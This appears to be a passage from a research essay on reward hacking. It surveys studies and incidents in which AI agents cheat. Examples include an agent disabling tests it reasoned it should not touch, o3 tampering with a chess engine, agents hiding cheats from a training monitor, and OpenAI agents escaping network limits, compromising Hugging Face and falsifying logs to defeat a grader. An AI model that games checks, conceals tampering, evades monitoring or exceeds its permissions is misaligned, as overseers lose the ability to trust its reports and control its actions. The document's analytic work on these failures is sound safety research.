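Cheating can also spread without being rewarded in training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if the cheat had been accepted. On a new problem, where they couldn't see teammates' work, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. Agents could therefore pick up the habit from each other even if a developer corrected every reward used in training. Vaid counts any cheat that passes an automated check, so these figures don't show whether agents moved from gaming to tampering.

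### Telling a model that exploits are allowed

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that the company used to train its own products. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. Once its exploits were succeeding in more than 2% of attempts, it also began to score worse on all six of the study's tests for other misbehaviour. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, it considered malicious goals, cooperated with bad actors, pretended to share its developers' aims and sabotaged research.

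When the researchers then told the model during training that the exploits were acceptable, it still learned them, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that forbidding the exploits could backfire. A model that learns to cheat despite a prohibition is also learning to ignore what its developers want, which may be why it starts to misbehave in other ways.

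Anthropic's study bears on Armstrong's view that an action counts as wireheading only relative to what the developers want. In the study, permitting the trick changed what the model did later in unrelated situations. This is evidence against a sceptic who says that Armstrong's tester and his meddlesome inspector differ only in how people label the trick. The permission changed neither the reward function nor what the model could reach, so a better description of either would not have predicted the effect.

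But the researchers presumably wanted working code in both cases and varied only what they told the model, so the effect depended on what the model understood them to want, not on what they actually wanted. Permission also doesn't separate gaming from tampering. A developer can permit a program that returns only the expected test answers, or permit the model to rewrite the test file. Either way, the reward doesn't show whether the program works. Intentions help explain how an exploit affects the model's later behaviour, but the causal path determines which part of the reward process needs repair.

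### Stating the task

If models game and tamper because nobody has told them what to do, clearer instructions should reduce both. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the 2017 gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models. The prompts included the grid, the symbol representing the model, and the available moves, but left out the goal and the reward rules, partly so that models would not recognise a familiar test and imitate safe behaviour.

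The table shows average scores over 100 episodes. Hidden reward is the designers' own measure of success, which corresponds to the intended reward.

| Model | Tomatoes: observed | Tomatoes: hidden | Boat race: observed | Boat race: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | −19.94 | −9.06 |
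| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 24.07 | 48.42 |

An agent in the garden can use a bucket to make every tomato look watered, which is input tampering. GPT-5-mini's observed reward of 13.26 was nearly four times its hidden reward, as one would expect if it used the bucket. But Çağatan and Zhao estimate that the highest possible observed reward was about 55, so the result looks more like occasional use than a consistent strategy. Nobody had told the model to water tomatoes, so it could have used the bucket without disregarding any instruction. The gap shows that the observed reward was wrong, but it doesn't show what the model was trying to do.

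Çağatan and Zhao tested a stated goal only in the boat race. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at greater length, scored 48.42 without being told the goal. They conclude that unclear instructions are not the main cause of the failure.

The result has limited relevance to gaming. Before the researchers stated the goal, the Instruct model's observed reward was −19.94, even lower than its hidden reward, so it was mostly failing to score and hardly exploiting a loophole. The instruction told it what to do. GPT-5-mini is a better example of gaming, since in one run it settled into stepping on and off a single arrow tile, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with that model. They also didn't test stating the goal in the garden, so the study doesn't show whether a clear instruction would reduce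 input tampering.

High hidden scores can be misleading too. In another grid, which tests whether an agent accepts being shut down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 after misidentifying the shutdown tile as an object to collect and walking into it.

The clearest gaming appeared when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models on the boat race. Before training, these models had poor observed and hidden rewards. After training, the two largest went back and forth on one tile, which gave them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had received an observed reward of about 24 for nearly perfect laps. The reward function therefore gave about as much reward for the loop as for the race. This is narrow misspecification, and the obvious repair would be to increase the reward for completed laps. Çağatan and Zhao did not train any models in the tomato garden,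 where the bucket would corrupt the evidence that such a repair relies on.

### When the model knows the rules

Other tests used tasks whose purpose was much clearer. In 2025, Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. As Philip Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, OpenAI's o3 altered the stored position of the pieces. It interfered with the game's software in 88% of its runs and never won normally. The instruction to win didn't specify that the moves had to be legal, although any chess player would have understood that.

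The UK AI Security Institute gave five models cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits on what they could do. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, according to a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). The institute's definition of cheating covers looking up existing answers, attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software, so only some of these cases would count as tampering.

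Prompt wording still matters. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios and found that their behaviour was highly sensitive to changes in the prompt. Some accurate information may even encourage cheating. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The statement explained clearly how the checker worked but was a poor guide to what a user would want.

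In some cases a model evidently knows the rule it is breaking. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable tests, then quietly disabled them, so a clearer instruction would probably have added little.

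### Putting the rule into the reward

Developers can also train against cheating by subtracting reward whenever a monitor detects it. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with an arithmetic puzzle in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. The model must combine a given set of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It returns a solution and a test for it, and earns full reward if the solution passes the test. The model can solve the puzzle, or it can cheat by replacing the test, removing one of the test's rules, or substituting an easier problem.

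The researchers added a monitor to the training process that detected replaced tests but neither of the other two cheats. With no penalty, the model learned to replace the test in most attempts. With a penalty, it never replaced the test, but in about 26% of attempts it removed the rule about using each number once, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. The size of the penalty made little difference.

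The agents in REALab, the simulated world with movable blocks, had also learned to tamper in ways that a detector missed. A defender of the remedy claim can again reply that the penalty was badly specified, and in this case the researchers left the gap on purpose. They argue that real monitors also make systematic errors, so a model trained against one may learn to exploit those errors.

Ward and colleagues told the model during training that exploits were acceptable, then removed that instruction for testing. The model still cheated, but less than one trained without the instruction. Anthropic had found that such permission could prevent cheating from leading to other misbehaviour, which is a different benefit from preventing the cheating itself.

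Their own method leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor to decide which parameters each attempt can change. They add two sets of parameters to the model. If the monitor detects cheating, the training update changes only one of these sets, which the researchers delete when training ends. Before the deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated in any form, including forms the monitor could not detect. On a version of the puzzle where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had at the start of training.

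This is good evidence against the remedy claim in its simple form. The reward function had the same flaw throughout, and adding a penalty to it led the model to hide its tampering. As with MONA, changing how the model learned from its reward worked. But the method still needs a monitor that catches some of the cheating, and the training also included separate coding problems that offered no way to cheat.

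### A check that the grader did not make

In all these examples, cheating could at least achieve the model's goal. In July 2026, however, a group of OpenAI's agents put great effort into defeating a check that did not exist.

The agents were taking part in an internal evaluation of cybersecurity skills. In each task, they had to exploit a particular software weakness and submit a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account. Many agents had already obtained flags by unauthorised means. They expected the grader to check whether they had used the intended weakness, based on the benchmark's published description. OpenAI's grader did not perform this check, but the agents looked for ways to defeat it. In the process, they broke out of their network restrictions and compromised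 parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident and published their findings as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a general way to cheat on the benchmark within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs. They broke into other systems largely to learn how the scorer worked. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified.

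An evaluation score is not necessarily a training reward, but it plays the same role here, as the number an agent might want to raise. The misspecification account explains why the original cheating worked. The grader gave credit for any correct flag, while the designers wanted credit only for flags obtained in the intended way. The account does not explain the concealment, because an agent would have received the same score for a flag whether its record was honest or falsified. Checking how each flag was obtained would have corrected the grader, but it would also have given the agents a real reason to falsify their records.

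The incident also poses a problem for the causal account. In a causal influence diagram of OpenAI's actual grader, no path would run from the record of an agent's commands to its score, so the diagram would show no incentive to alter the record. The agents in effect acted on a different diagram, based on the published description. Their access to other systems let them cause the damage, but altering the record gave them no control over the score.

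Either account can accommodate this by referring to the reward process that the agent believes in. Højmark and colleagues likewise define reward-seeking as acting on what a model believes its grader rewards, and they measure it by giving models contrasting beliefs about the grader. Apollo Research, which carried out the work with OpenAI, reports that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training, which is some evidence against Turner's view that reward is not usually what trained agents pursue. Models can also misjudge their feedback, as Nik Khah's did when they accused honest sources of lying. Correcting the real grader may therefore not change a model's behaviour if the model expects a different grader.

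The agents tried to learn about the scorer, much as Cohen predicts an advanced agent would investigate where its reward comes from. But an agent that only wanted its answer accepted would also want to know how the scorer worked, so the incident doesn't establish that the agents valued the score for its own sake.

### When stopping earns nothing

Gans and Holden offer an explanation based on the size of the rewards. No OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent that stopped would earn nothing, and the worst punishment the agents expected, disqualification, would also leave them with nothing.

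A simplified version of their model shows the problem. Suppose an accepted flag is worth 1, stopping is worth 0, and an unauthorised attempt always produces a flag, with a probability *q* that the grader detects how the agent got it. If detection only cancels the credit, the attempt is worth 1 − q, which is never worse than stopping. If the designers also subtract a fine *F*, the attempt is worth

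1 − q − qF,

and the agent does better to stop if F is greater than (1 − q)/q. With a detection rate of 10%, the fine has to exceed 9. With a rate of 1%, it has to exceed 99. The designers could instead give some credit for stopping. At a detection rate of 10%, with no fine, that credit would have to exceed 0.9, which would also tempt agents to give up on tasks they could solve.

Gans and Holden's analysis gives the remedy claim some support, because both remedies change the specification. They find that rare checks with large enough penalties can deter every type of agent, but only if the evidence of cheating survives attempts to hide it and the agent cannot find out in advance when the checks will happen. If the agent can erase the evidence and still gain from cheating, *q* can fall to zero, and then no penalty is large enough. More frequent checks can also lead the agents that still cheat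 to hide it better. A better reward can therefore deter cheating when the agent has no access to the evidence, but it does not remove that access.

They think the evidence of the main violation survived in July, and that the problems were the size of the penalty and the choice of a fixed grader that was worth learning about. They also warn that announcing a sanction does not necessarily change how an AI agent ranks its options.

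Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about impossible tasks after security incidents involving its own models. It said its pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a faulty security task with no permitted solution to see what a model does when it can't succeed honestly. The company has also renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward bad behaviour. This approach follows from the misspecification view, though Anthropic says reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

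OpenAI's agents also reached the company's own systems. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* notes that this happened after the week of 7 to 13 July, the focus of the METR investigation. OpenAI described the compromise in a presentation at Black Hat, a security conference.

Changing the settings comes closer to function tampering than falsifying a record does, because the settings are part of the machinery that produces the score. The tampering succeeded only if the changes affected how the grader scored the agents. Retrieving the grading code altered nothing, but it could have corrected the agents' mistake about the missing check. A developer would benefit from protecting the settings and keeping the code private in either case, and could not do either by changing the scoring formula.

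### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated when run as agents on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs on the same benchmark, according to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下*. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Such large differences suggest that giving a capable model access to its tests does not inevitably lead to cheating. But even a rate of 0.8% would mean about eight cheats in every thousand similar tasks.

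These rates don't show how common tampering is, because Gray Swan counts it together with other kinds of cheating. By Faisal's account, the benchmark covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is harmful but doesn't interfere with the scorer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an earlier test of 13 models, also counts skipped checks and answers inferred from clues near the task along with tampering. Its rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

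Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* counts test tampering separately in a collection of 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted the complaints, labelling 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering, and a complaint can have both labels. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they include only behaviour that a user noticed and reported.
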